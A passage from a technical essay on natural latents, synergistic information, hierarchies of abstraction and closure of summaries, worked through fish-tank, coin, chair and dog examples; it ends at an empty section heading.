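By the theorem, the bias should determine the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch gives its own median exactly and so only one of the errors counts. Calculating the remaining uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large in this example, though still small enough to be useful.

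### The two halves of the tank

For the tank, let the two parts be the left and right halves, with fifty cells each. The temperature $T$ mediates exactly between them because the noise is independent across cells. But no set of noisy cells can determine every decimal place of $T$, so the full value isn't redundant, though a rounded value might be.

Take $T$ to the nearest degree. Before any reading, the agent has about 3.1 bits of doubt about it, given the earlier expectation of 25°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. The average of fifty cells differs from $T$ by about 0.14°C, since $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. That identifies the nearest degree unless $T$ is close to a boundary such as 24.5°C, and leaves about 0.37 bits of doubt on average. A single cell is within only about 1°C of $T$, and leaves about 2.0 bits. (An agent with no prior expectation of the temperature would have 2.1 bits of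 doubt after seeing one cell and still about 0.37 after seeing fifty.)

This difference affects what the theorem guarantees about translation. Rounded $T$ has a redundancy error of 0.37 bits over the halves, so any variable that mediates exactly between them must determine it to within 0.74 bits. If the parts are single cells, the bound is about 3.9 bits, which guarantees nothing because rounded $T$ has only 3.1 bits of uncertainty to begin with.

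Rounding has a cost, however. Suppose Alice knows only that the water is at 25°C to the nearest degree. If the left half averages 25.4°C, she should still expect the right half to be a little above 25°C, so the halves are no longer exactly independent. Finer rounding reduces this error but makes the value harder to recover from one half:

| $T$ rounded to | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
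| 0.5°C | 0.74 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 1°C | 0.37 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 2°C | 0.18 bits | 1.5 bits |

The halves share about 3.3 bits in total, so a whole degree accounts for most but not all of the connection. *$500 Bounty Problem* includes a related case in which someone keeps only the first binary digit of a coin's bias. This loses little, because the flips cannot reveal the later digits. In the tank, rounding to a whole degree also discards detail that fifty cells could have revealed.

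If the tank had a hundred times as many cells, each half would determine $T$ ten times as precisely, so Alice could round to 0.1°C with the same two errors she now has at 1°C. Those errors would matter less in proportion, because the halves would then share about 6.6 bits. Whether a few tenths of a bit is a large error therefore depends on how much information the halves share.

### When no natural latent exists

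If the parts are three flips of a coin with an unknown bias, no informative natural latent exists, even approximately. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip reveals very little about it. Any variable that can be recovered from the first flip contains at most one bit, so it must be either a constant or a relabeling of that flip's result. The other two flips don't reveal the result of the first, and knowing the first doesn't make the other two independent of each other.

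The word "informative" matters, because a poor latent is always available. As Harwood showed in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, an agent that models two parts $X$ and $Y$ can use a constant as its latent, with a mediation error of $I(X;Y)$ and no other. Or it can copy one of the parts, which mediates perfectly but is hard to recover from the other part. The better of these options has an error of at most

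$$\min\big[\,I(X;Y),\; H(X \mid Y),\; H(Y \mid X)\,\big]$$

If every bias is equally likely, three flips share only about 0.21 bits in total, so a constant has little error as a summary, but only because there is almost nothing to explain. On the two original cards, a constant and a copy both have an error of 1 bit, whereas coin C has none. A summary is interesting when it does much better than both a constant and a copy.

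Grouping the parts often makes this possible. A thousand separate flips have the same problem as three, but the first 500 and the second 500 each give a good estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping die rolls too, partly because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows. Grouping also loses little for their purposes. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* points out that redundancy over two or three large groups, rather than over every single part, is enough to show that two agents' latents match.

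A weaker form of redundancy achieves something similar without grouping. It requires only that we can recover the latent after leaving out any single part. The tank would easily meet this condition, since any 99 cells give $T$ to within about 0.1°C. But the resulting guarantees are weaker.

Large groups don't help every candidate. Take some of the features to which a rule could respond:

- The temperature of cell 17 is known exactly in one half of the tank, but the other half gives it only to within about 1°C. It also leaves the halves dependent, because cell 17 is a poor guide to $T$.
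- Whether an odd number of cells are above 25°C is almost completely uncertain to someone who sees only one half, since the count in the other half could be odd or even. Knowing the answer does almost nothing to make the halves independent.
- The average of all the cells is very close to $T$, and either half gives it to within about 0.1°C.

The right summary also depends on how the parts interact. Physicists often model a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions of the grid are nearly independent and need no summary. When it is strong, most of the tiny magnets point the same way, and that common direction is the natural latent between distant regions. It works only for regions that are far enough apart, because neighbouring regions also influence each other directly. Similarly, if the tank's pump failed,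 warm water would collect near the top, and one temperature would no longer explain what nearby cells have in common.

### How robust is the definition?

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when their predictions differ slightly.

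The counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits and sends out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input exactly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a chance of one in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the input is a natural latent between the two ends of the channel and contains a million bits, while for Bob, a constant is a natural latent and contains none. The error on each latent is about a billionth of a bit. Yet their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual information-theoretic measure, because that much evidence would convert either agent to the other's view.

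Commenters questioned whether this is a weakness. One compared it to a short paper with a decisive experiment, which could rightly change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity. A realistic agent might also find a summary for each hypothesis separately and then weigh the two hypotheses. Both points seem reasonable. Alice and Bob do hold very different beliefs, and a distance of 50 bits is a poor measure of how different. But the counterexample still rules out the general guarantee one would want, since two agents rarely make exactly the same predictions.

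One partial remedy is to construct the latent by "resampling", which means drawing a new value for each part from its probability distribution given the other parts. In the example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but what they imply about the channel differs by only about 100 bits. A July 2024 addition to the post extended this to a general bound, which gets worse as the number of parts grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* takes another approach. If a latent over a mixture of several models stays natural when the weights on the models change, it is approximately natural under each model separately. The agent can therefore test a summary by varying the weight it gives each model.

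A second problem concerned latents that contain randomness of their own. If someone writes an unrelated coin toss next to the value of coin C, the pair still explains what the two cards share, but an agent can't learn the extra toss from either card. A looser form of redundancy allows this, requiring only that an agent who knows one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Latents that meet this looser condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the stricter one are called deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists.

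Their first proof depended on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a post presenting a theorem that resampling a stochastic latent from one of two parts increases its redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Harwood found a mistake in the theorem's proof. It used a simpler approximate formula that is accurate only when the relative differences between probabilities are small. The proof tried to meet this condition by scaling all the errors down, but this shrank the probabilities at the same rate as the differences between them, so the relative differences stayed just as large. Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample exceeded the ninefold limit, and in a later one the ratio grew without limit, so no larger number could replace nine. The post's writers accepted this and estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

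They then proved a narrower result. If one forces a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, and then the other, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately. The most general version of this conjecture failed a numerical test. Harwood and Gillen compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents by computer. In the family of distributions they plotted, the deterministic latent's total error never seemed to be more than about twice the stochastic one's. This was encouraging but covered only simple cases.

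In August 2026 a new proof appeared as a "Redux" of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post that had contained the broken one. The new proof is only two months old, and the first also looked complete until two outsiders checked it closely, so some caution is sensible. The main theorems of the 2025 paper ("mediator determines redund", its three corollaries and the translation theorem) don't depend on the new proof, because that paper uses the deterministic definition from the start. The open weakness is the assumption that the agents make the same predictions.

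### Natural, compact and useful summaries

A summary can compress a system well without being natural. Suppose a faulty heating element makes the temperature of cell 17 swing with a standard deviation of 25°C, independently of everything else. The single number that best reconstructs all hundred temperatures, measured by total squared error, is now little more than the temperature of cell 17. Its variance is about 625, whereas $T$ contributes a variance of 4 to each of the hundred cells, or 400 in all. But the natural summary is still $T$, because the swings can't be inferred from the other half of the tank and don't help to predict it.

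Accurate compression can also keep too much. A file with the exact temperatures of all fifty cells in the left half mediates between the halves, but most of its contents are noise that the right half doesn't share, and accurate compression preserves that noise. Standard compression methods aim to describe the data in as little space as possible, whereas a natural latent describes only the information that appears in more than one place.

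Whether a variable is a natural latent doesn't depend on anyone's reward, so a natural summary can differ from a useful one. The average of the four sensor cells is very useful to the controller that reads them, but a controller with its own four-cell sensor in another corner can recover that average only to within about 0.7°C, because both averages contain noise. Conversely, the salt concentration in well-mixed seawater could be a natural latent over the two halves of a tank and still be of no use to a controller that can only switch a heater on.

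A cluster's natural summary depends on the agent's predictions and on how the agent divides the environment into parts. The tank calculations began with two groups of water cells that someone had already chosen. If one group had been water and the other air in a different building, they might have shared nothing worth summarising.

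## Which clusters count as objects

The parts of a cluster can share several things, and different rules may depend on different ones. For example, the average energy of an isolated gas near equilibrium never changes, so anyone who knew the state of all the molecules at one moment could calculate it. Collisions soon scramble everything else. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the energy as a natural latent between states of the gas at well-separated times, and between well-separated regions at one time.

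A gas in a cylinder with a moving piston can also gain heat, lose heat and change volume. At any one moment, a small region of it then shows the temperature, pressure and density of the rest, and once one knows these, distant regions are roughly independent. Any two of the three are enough, because the ideal gas law gives the other:

$$P = \frac{n}{V} R T$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $n/V$ the amount of gas per unit of volume, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant.

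Suppose two cylinders push against each other through a shared piston. They settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures. The pressure is a natural latent across both cylinders, while the pressure and temperature together are a natural latent only within each cylinder. So the pair might be one object for a rule about pressure and two for a rule about temperature. If the cylinders exchange heat instead, they share a temperature.

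A wooden chair has two natural latents, each over a different set of parts. The first is the chair's position and orientation at one moment, and the parts are the legs, the seat and the back. Someone who knows the chair's shape can see one leg and work out where everything else is, and the small vibrations that remain are roughly independent. The second is the chair's geometry, and the parts are the chair's states at different moments. The geometry is visible in each state, and once it is known, where the chair stood last month does little to predict where it stands today. A rule for straightening a crooked chair would check its position and orientation, and a rule for repairing a broken one would check its geometry.

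This description ignores sound and heat, which travel through the wood and connect neighbouring parts. Wentworth and Lorell treat these as background, so that position and orientation are a natural latent given the temperature and the acoustics. If a leg comes off, we can no longer infer the seat's position from the leg's, and it makes less sense to treat the two as one object.

When a gas freezes, the set of natural variables changes, as well as their values. Pieces of a rigid solid share a position, an orientation and a lasting shape, which regions of a gas do not. Wentworth and Lorell regard this change in variables as the defining feature of a phase change, and say that temperature and pressure are presumably no longer a natural latent in the solid. That claim needs qualification, since a solid at equilibrium still has one temperature throughout, but the temperature no longer accounts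 for everything the pieces have in common.

A heuristic that keeps checking the old summary could then miss large changes. If the fish tank froze, it would stay at about 0°C until all the water had solidified, so the tank rule would get the same reading from a thin crust of ice as from an almost solid block. With no heat loss, the 200-watt heater would need about 46 hours to melt the block, and the temperature would not rise during that time.

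### Individuals and kinds

"This dog" and "dogs" summarize different things. An individual dog is like the chair: its parts move together, and much of its appearance lasts from one day to the next. For dogs as a kind, the parts are groups of dogs. A single dog is too small a part, because it might have only three legs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest using two random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Each group gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, and beyond those properties, one group provides little information about the other. Close relatives have more in common than these general properties, so it helps to keep each litter in one group.

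Nobody knows all the information in this summary. The typical dog genome alone takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, yet people seem to organise their thinking around "dogs". Wentworth and Lorell have some intuitions about why this is useful but consider it an open question.

A heuristic may depend on information about both an individual and its kind. Someone who backs away from a growling dog is responding to that dog, but the growl is alarming only because of what growling dogs tend to do. The tank rule checks the temperature of this tank's water, and its threshold of 23.5°C reflects what suits this kind of fish.

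### Clusters in thingspace

The account of kinds looks circular. The general properties of dogs define the kind, but finding those properties apparently requires already knowing which animals are dogs.

Wentworth and Lorell's answer uses an older picture called "thingspace". Every thing is a point in an imaginary space, and its coordinates are its properties, such as its weight or the loudness of its bark. The word "dog" refers to a dense cluster of points, and a three-legged dog is a point near the cluster's edge. On this view, the circularity is the kind that any clustering algorithm has. A standard algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between assigning each point to the best-fitting cluster and recalculating each cluster's properties from its members.

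Suppose a tank contains six fish that are 3, 4, 5, 11, 12 and 13 cm long. Someone guesses that there are two kinds, with typical lengths of 4 and 5 cm. The two smallest fish are closer to 4 cm and the other four are closer to 5 cm. The average lengths of these groups are 3.5 and 10.25 cm, so the 5 cm fish now belongs with the small ones. The averages become 4 and 12 cm and then stop changing. The method found the two groups even though the definition was circular and the first guess was poor.

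Wentworth and Lorell see a natural latent in each step. Whether something is a dog is a natural latent over its properties, because one can tell from its face, its genome or its bark, and many of these properties are roughly independent once one knows whether it is a dog. The cluster's general properties are a natural latent over its members.

A reader objected that this only moves the problem, since someone who thinks of comparing fur, barks and genomes already knows what dogs are like. Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty, provided they aren't equivalent. For example, $x = 2y$ and $y = x/2$ leave both numbers undetermined, but $x = 2y$ and $y = x - 3$ have only one solution, $x = 6$ and $y = 3$. The two steps of a clustering algorithm aren't equivalent either, so together they can have several solutions, but usually not many.

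That deals with the circularity but not with the choice of properties, which Wentworth agreed was a separate issue. The hope is that dogs form a cluster under almost any broad selection of properties. This seems plausible because dogs differ from cats in thousands of ways. It seems less plausible for the six fish, which might group quite differently if someone sorted them by colour.

People can also change which clusters exist. If manufacturers built enough vehicles halfway between a minivan and a pickup truck, those two clusters might merge. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this doesn't make the clusters arbitrary, because someone has to build the vehicles and can't merge the clusters just by deciding to see the existing ones differently. They make the same argument about laws. People can change the law, but as long as many police officers and courts agree on it, an outsider could learn it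 from any large group of them.

### The dog and its atoms

All these examples begin with fairly large parts. Ruthenis asked how the theory would apply to a dog at the level of atoms. An atom in a particular state could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so you can't tell from a single atom that the animal is a dog, and the redundancy condition fails. A single atom does carry a tiny amount of information, since flesh near the edge of a box of fixed size is more likely to be part of an elephant.

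One can identify the dog from enough of its atoms taken together. Rebbin (2025) distinguishes redundant information, which several sets of elements each contain, from synergistic information, which is available only from the elements jointly.

The standard example is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If $A$ and $B$ are fair coin tosses and $S$ is their exclusive-or, then

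$$I(A;S) = 0, \qquad I(B;S) = 0, \qquad I(A,B;S) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

One coin alone gives no information about whether the two differ, but both together determine it. Ruthenis generalises this to any set of variables $X$. The synergistic variable of the set is the variable $s$ that maximises $I(X;s)$, subject to $I(X_i;s) = 0$ for every smaller subset $X_i$.

A synergistic variable isn't necessarily worth tracking. If the agent knows that $T$ is exactly 25°C, then whether an odd number of cells are above 25°C is purely synergistic, but it doesn't affect the fish. A theory that counts dogs as objects because they are synergistic therefore needs some other reason to exclude this variable.

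Ruthenis also described a harder case, a tiny machine designed atom by atom. Whether the machine is extracting resources or travelling looks like a good high-level summary of its atoms. But the position of one appendage may fit both activities, and perhaps no other small part reveals which one the machine is doing. Dogs are an easier case because they carry DNA throughout their bodies.

### Larger chunks and random samples

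The simplest reply is to use larger parts, much as Wentworth and Lorell grouped coin flips. A head or a paw is enough to identify a dog. But the necessary size varies, since a tiny chunk may be enough if it contains DNA, while a much larger chunk from inside the stomach may not be. Ruthenis made a similar point about books, whose topic may be obvious from the chapter titles but not from an anecdote. A short continuous passage also reveals more than the same number of letters picked at random throughout the book. Conversely, three scattered atoms could be enough to identify the nanomachine's state when a solid chunk of one appendage is not.

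The parts could also be moments in time, since every frame of a video shows the whole dog. Ruthenis considered this but found it unambitious, because so many abstractions seem to be about how parts work together. It also wouldn't help much with what the nanomachine is doing, because that can change from one moment to the next.

Wentworth agreed that redundancy across single atoms is too strict a condition. The weaker form, which leaves out only one part at a time, is too loose, because a dog is still recognisable without far more than one of its atoms. Wentworth's intuition was that the right condition lies in between, perhaps that the dog should be recognisable from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. Ideally, a theorem would then show that the atoms have some simple relationship to one another once one knows that they make up a dog.

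An encoding trick defeats the straightforward version of this test. Suppose an engineer hides a secret number from 0 to 100 in the tank's hundred cells. The engineer picks a random step, also from 0 to 100, and gives cell 1 the secret plus one step, cell 2 the secret plus two steps, and so on, returning to 0 after 100. With a secret of 40 and a step of 30, the first three cells contain 70, 100 and 29. Anyone who sees cells 1 and 2 can subtract 70 from 100 to get the step, then subtract the step from 70 to get the secret. But seeing only one cell reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is compatible with it.

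So any 2% of the cells reveal the secret, which therefore passes the test. But knowing the secret doesn't make the cells independent, since anyone who knows it and sees one cell can calculate the other 99. This is a simple case of Shamir's scheme for dividing a secret among several people. Wentworth thought that such tricks would require each variable to hold an enormous amount of information, and that a reasonable limit on their size might therefore make the idea work. Each cell here holds less than seven bits, so the limit would have to be quite strict.

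### Ruthenis's hierarchy of abstractions

Ruthenis's own proposal was to build abstractions in levels, so that one never has to go from atoms to dogs in a single step. In September 2025, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* described a procedure for doing this. The first version assumes that there is no synergistic information:

1. List every subset of the variables.
2. For each subset, find the information that all its members contain.
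3. If all the members of a larger subset around it also contain some of that information, remove it from the smaller subset's share.
4. Delete any subset that has nothing left.
5. Of the remaining subsets, place larger ones above the smaller ones they contain.

For example, suppose thermometers 1 and 2 are in the fish tank and thermometer 3 is elsewhere in the room. All three readings depend on whether the room is warm ($R$), and the readings in the tank also depend on whether the water heater is on ($W$). Each thermometer may also have its own fault ($N_1$, $N_2$ or $N_3$). Assume that all five variables are fair coin tosses and that each reading is detailed enough to reveal everything that affects it.

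| Thermometers | What all of them contain | What is left after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $R$ | $R$ |
| 1 and 2 | $R$, $W$ | $W$ |
| 1 and 3 | $R$ | nothing |
| 2 and 3 | $R$ | nothing |
| 1 | $R$, $W$, $N_1$ | $N_1$ |
| 2 | $R$, $W$, $N_2$ | $N_2$ |
| 3 | $R$, $N_3$ | $N_3$ |

The three readings contain eight bits in total, three of which are repeats. The procedure keeps the other five and arranges them with $R$ at the top, $W$ below it and the faults at the bottom. Given $R$, $W$ is a natural latent between thermometers 1 and 2, because both readings reveal it and nothing else connects the two readings.

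The items in the hierarchy are ingredients of objects and may mean little by themselves. One can't tell how warm the water is from $W$ without adding $R$ back. Ruthenis gives the example of a toy shop where the top item is "a product", the top two together are "a toy", and the top three together are "a toy car". The second item alone would be something like "toyness", which has no clear meaning.

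### Adding synergistic information

To include dogs, Ruthenis adds a first step that computes the synergistic variable of every subset of variables and adds it to the list of variables. A strand of DNA, the shape of a skull and the sound of a bark each depend on many atoms in the right arrangement, so Ruthenis suggests that each contains synergistic information about its atoms. "Dog" is then the information that these features share, which fits the fact that no single atom or feature is essential to being a dog.

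Whether a variable is redundant or synergistic also depends on what one already knows. A dog's head is enough to identify a dog if one knows that one is looking at an ordinary animal, but otherwise it might belong to a statue. Ruthenis suggests that "dog" is synergistic over the features for someone who could be looking at anything, and redundant across them for someone who knows that it is an animal. Similarly, coins $A$ and $B$ become dependent only once one knows whether they match.

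An earlier sketch of the hierarchy used two levels for the nanomachine. One could infer the states of the machine's modules from its atoms, and what the machine was doing from any subset of the modules. Ruthenis warned that this didn't quite work. The sketch seems to assume that the machine's activity is redundant across its modules, which the example put in doubt. If every module's state is compatible with both activities, the activity is synergistic at the module level too, and has much the same place in the hierarchy as the odd-or-even count.

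### Double counting

The extra step counts some information twice. Two fair coins have 2 bits of entropy, but listing their exclusive-or as well brings the total to 3. The aim was to find the most compact description, so Ruthenis called this an unsolved "fatal problem/small inconvenience". The double counting affects even the thermometers, because whether faults $N_1$ and $N_2$ match is synergistic over the first two readings. The five-bit description grows to at least six bits, and the extra bit describes only noise.

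Ruthenis tentatively proposed that the description must also cover the system's laws. This would increase the total information, and the extra bits might not be repeats. Ruthenis admitted that this reasoning was recent and might be fundamentally confused. A commenter suggested instead recording that $S$ is an effect of $A$ and $B$. Anyone who has $A$ and $B$ can then calculate $S$, so $S$ adds nothing to the description's length. Ruthenis found this somewhat inelegant but workable.

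The hierarchy closely resembles partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, according to *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024). It divides the information that several sources give about a target into separate pieces. With two sources, $X$ and $Y$, and a target $Z$, there are four pieces, one redundant, one unique to each source and one synergistic:

$$I(X;Z) = Red + Unq_X$$

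$$I(Y;Z) = Red + Unq_Y$$

$$I(X,Y;Z) = Red + Unq_X + Unq_Y + Syn$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one piece separately, usually the redundant one. Nobody has found a definition that everyone accepts. Suppose the sources are two independent coins and the target is whether both land heads. Each coin gives about 0.31 bits about the target. Part of this looks redundant, since tails on either coin rules out two heads. But the coins share no information with each other, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a proof that certain plausible requirements force the redundancy to be zero in such cases. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) identifies three properties that each extend a standard feature of information theory, and proves that any two are compatible but all three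 together are not.

Ruthenis saw the resemblance as a good sign, but the decomposition double counts information when there are three sources. Ruthenis had thought it would avoid this because it only adds and subtracts amounts of information, without defining any variables. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) includes an earlier proof that uses $A$, $B$ and $S$ as the sources and all three together as the target. The total is 2 bits, but the decomposition contains three pieces of 1 bit each. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical pieces but different totals, so no formula can recover the total from the pieces in every case. This holds for any measure of redundancy that meets the decomposition's basic axioms, so a better measure would not solve the problem by itself. *The Whole Is Less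 than the Sum of Parts* (2025) proposes a new framework, but only for three variables.

In *Research Agenda*, also from September 2025, Ruthenis nevertheless described the theory of learning abstractions as well developed. Ruthenis thought machine learning should be able to do the rest, given correct definitions of unique, redundant and synergistic variables, but the theorems above make that a lot to assume. Ruthenis also expected the lack of an agreed measure to matter little in a world with neat abstractions. This may be true for cases like the thermometers, where it's obvious what the readings share.

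A commenter suggested a possibly simpler approach, which is to define "dog" as whatever one can work out from each subset in some collection, such as the head, the paw and a strand of DNA. The subsets can differ in size and can overlap. Ruthenis reworked the hierarchy along these lines and thought the new definition felt more correct. The new definition no longer needs a separate synergistic variable for every subset, but a learner still has to find the right collection among a vast number of subsets.

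### What a heuristic's condition can check

At present, the formal definition works well for the water in the tank, a gas near equilibrium or a rigid chair. There are many ways to divide each of these into large parts, and most of them give the same summary. A heuristic's condition $c$ can therefore use whichever part the agent happens to see. The definition also covers "this is a dog" if the world-model already has nodes for heads and barks, but it doesn't explain how the agent gets those nodes from atoms. (Dogs also move from one set of nodes to another, which is a separate difficulty.)

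States that depend on how all the parts fit together still fall outside the definition. The nanomachine's activity is one of these, and some patterns a chess grandmaster recognises may be others. In a knight fork, for example, a knight attacks two pieces at once. Whether there is a fork depends on where all three pieces stand, so a player who could see only half the board might not be able to tell. Openings are more redundant, since a player can often recognise one from either the first few moves or the position they lead to. So Ruthenis's own example of a heuristic might fit the formal definition for some patterns but not for others.

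A heuristic can still check such states, because $c$ can be any function of the slice. If learned heuristics often do so, then either Ruthenis's intuition has exceptions or natural abstractions include more than natural latents. But these states are much harder to check with incomplete information. A hallway light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions, so someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the light is on. By contrast, if the tank's controller loses one of its four sensor cells, the standard deviation of its estimate of $T$ rises only from about 0.49°C to 0.55°C.

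## Tracking an object with a high-level model

The estimates so far have come from readings at a single moment. A controller that runs continuously can also use its earlier estimates. It repeatedly predicts the object's next summary from the present one, then corrects the prediction with new observations. Engineers call this a filter.

Suppose the tank's controller predicts that the water is at 24.0°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and its four sensor cells then average 23.2°C. Each cell has 1°C of noise, so the average of four also has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The controller weights each figure by one divided by its variance, which gives the more certain figure more influence:

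$$\hat{T} = \frac{24.0/0.5^2 + 23.2/0.5^2}{1/0.5^2 + 1/0.5^2} = 23.6, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.5^2 + 1/0.5^2}} \approx 0.35$$

The two figures are equally uncertain, so the result lies halfway between them, and it is more precise than either.

For the next prediction, suppose the room is at 20°C, the heater is off, and the water loses 5% of its excess over the room at each step:

$$T^{t+1} = 20 + 0.95\,(T^t - 20)$$

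The water should fall from 23.6°C to about 23.4°C. The tank rule requires at least 23.5°C, so its condition holds now but fails on the forecast. If the condition depended only on the present, the heater would stay off for another step, even though the controller already has enough information to expect a problem. This is the practical reason for letting $c$ depend on a stretch of time. The margins are thin relative to the uncertainty, though, so the chance that the water is too cold is already 39% now and rises only to 59% on the forecast.

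At the next step, the prediction of 23.4°C has a standard deviation of 0.34°C. If the sensor cells now average 23.9°C, the corrected estimate is about 23.6°C, with a standard deviation of 0.28°C. The new reading gets 31% of the weight because the prediction already contains information from earlier readings. This calculation assumes that mixing gives the cells fresh noise between readings. If draughts and feeding also shift the water's temperature randomly by about 0.2°C at each step, the standard deviation settles at about 0.27°C, roughly half that of a single reading.

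### Running the model forwards and backwards

Ruthenis's model has two functions for moving an estimate through time:

$$run: M^{t,d} \times A^t \to M^{t+1,\,d-1}$$

$$back: M^{t,d} \times A^{t-1} \to M^{t-1,\,d-1}$$

Here $d$ is the number of links the world-model extends beyond the observation and action nodes. The function $run$, which a heuristic's search also uses, performs the prediction step, and $back$ does the same for the previous moment. Each use of either function removes the outermost layer of nodes. The correction step needs no separate function, because the world-model already depends on the agent's information, which includes each new reading.

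Ruthenis allows the backward function only under some assumptions about how nodes update, and the tank shows why. If the heater is off throughout and nothing else disturbs the water, an estimate of 23.6 ± 0.35°C implies 22.2 ± 0.2°C ten steps from now, but 26.0 ± 0.6°C ten steps ago. Cooling brings different starting temperatures closer together, so the uncertainty shrinks going forward and grows going backward. The present temperature gives almost no information about the temperature far enough back.

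A good summary also reduces the loss of outer layers, because the next value of $T$ depends only on its current value, the heater and the room. As long as the room stays near 20°C, the controller can forecast any number of steps ahead. But this works only if the next value of $T$ doesn't depend on how the temperatures vary from cell to cell.

### Closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a summary with this property closed. Let $X$ be the detailed state of a system and $Z$ a summary calculated from it. The summary is informationally closed if, for someone who knows its past, the detailed past adds nothing to the prediction of its future:

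$$I(X_{past};\, Z_{future} \mid Z_{past}) = 0$$

Rosas and colleagues use the analogy of a computer program that adds two numbers. The answer depends on the numbers and not on individual electrons in the transistors, so a programmer can predict it without knowing any physics. *Software in the natural world* also defines causal closure, which *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the field, describes as the ability to control a system at the large scale without any lower-level knowledge. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, although the causal reading is guaranteed only when $X$ describes the whole system.

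The condition is easiest to check in a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. Merging some of its states into groups works if every state in a group has the same chance of leading to each group. The chain is then "lumpable". For three states $a$, $b$ and $c$, merging $a$ and $b$ requires only that

$$p(c \mid a) = p(c \mid b)$$

Suppose a fish can be at the top left, at the bottom left or in the right half of a tank, and an observer records only whether it is on the left or the right. The tank is either open throughout or has a rock blocking most of the lower route between the halves.

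| Fish now | Top left next | Bottom left next | Right half next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tank, top left | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Open tank, bottom left | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Tank with rock, top left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tank with rock, bottom left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the open tank, a fish on the left has a 20% chance of crossing wherever it is on that side, so the observer only needs to know "left" to predict the chance of crossing. With the rock, the chance is 30% from the top and 10% from the bottom, so the summary is not closed, because "left" is no longer enough to predict that chance.

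The observer can recover some of the missing detail from the summary's history. Suppose that, with the rock in place, a fish coming from the right always arrives at the top left. Its chance of crossing back is 30% at first, 24% after one more step on the left, 20% after two, and eventually about 14%, because a fish that has stayed for a long time has probably gone to the bottom. The time the fish has spent on the left therefore helps the observer predict whether it will cross back, though it wouldn't help someone who could see exactly where the fish was.

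This is a common result of discarding detail. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026), a study of how moving particles carry quantities such as heat, notes that eliminating microscopic variables generally makes the behavior of the remaining ones depend on their past and on unresolved starting conditions. Its numerical evidence covers only linear systems near equilibrium, but the fish example shows the same effect in a much simpler system.

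Sometimes remembering earlier values of a summary is enough to determine its next value. Rosas and colleagues describe a system that cycles through four states, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and back to $a$. If an observer records $a$ and $b$ as A, and $c$ and $d$ as B, the record repeats AABB. The next letter can't be determined from one letter, but it can from the last two. The summary is therefore closed if the observer remembers one earlier value, even though the chain isn't lumpable in the ordinary sense. Similarly, one position of a thrown ball doesn't show where it is going, but two recent positions do. A heuristic can use such summaries because its slice may include the past.

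### Closure that fails silently or means nothing

An agent may not notice that closure has failed. In another of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a system has four states. From 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. An observer merges 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and remembering more of it doesn't improve the observer's predictions. Yet someone who knew the detailed state could predict the next letter with certainty, so the summary loses a full bit of information about that letter, and the observer can't detect the loss from the record alone.

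Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead passes the test, because every state then has an even chance of leading to either group. But those even odds also make the summary useless for prediction. Any source of pure noise is likewise closed but uninformative, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, and so is a constant. They therefore suggest also classifying summaries by the patterns in their behaviour, which puts noise and constants together in a trivial class.

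A closed summary can also be impossible to correct. Rosas and colleagues give an example of a conserved quantity in a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours now contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Every cell contributes to three new values, so whether the total is odd or even never changes. This makes it easy to predict, but as with the tank's odd-or-even count, someone who misses even one cell can't tell whether the total is odd or even.

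Conversely, a summary can be natural without being closed. Suppose the pump mixes the water well, but a mechanical thermostat in cell 17 controls the heater. Any large part of the tank then gives a good estimate of $T$, but the next value of $T$ depends on whether cell 17 is slightly too cold. A controller that tracks an object from partial observations therefore needs redundancy for the correction step and closure for the prediction step.

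### The tank with and without its pump

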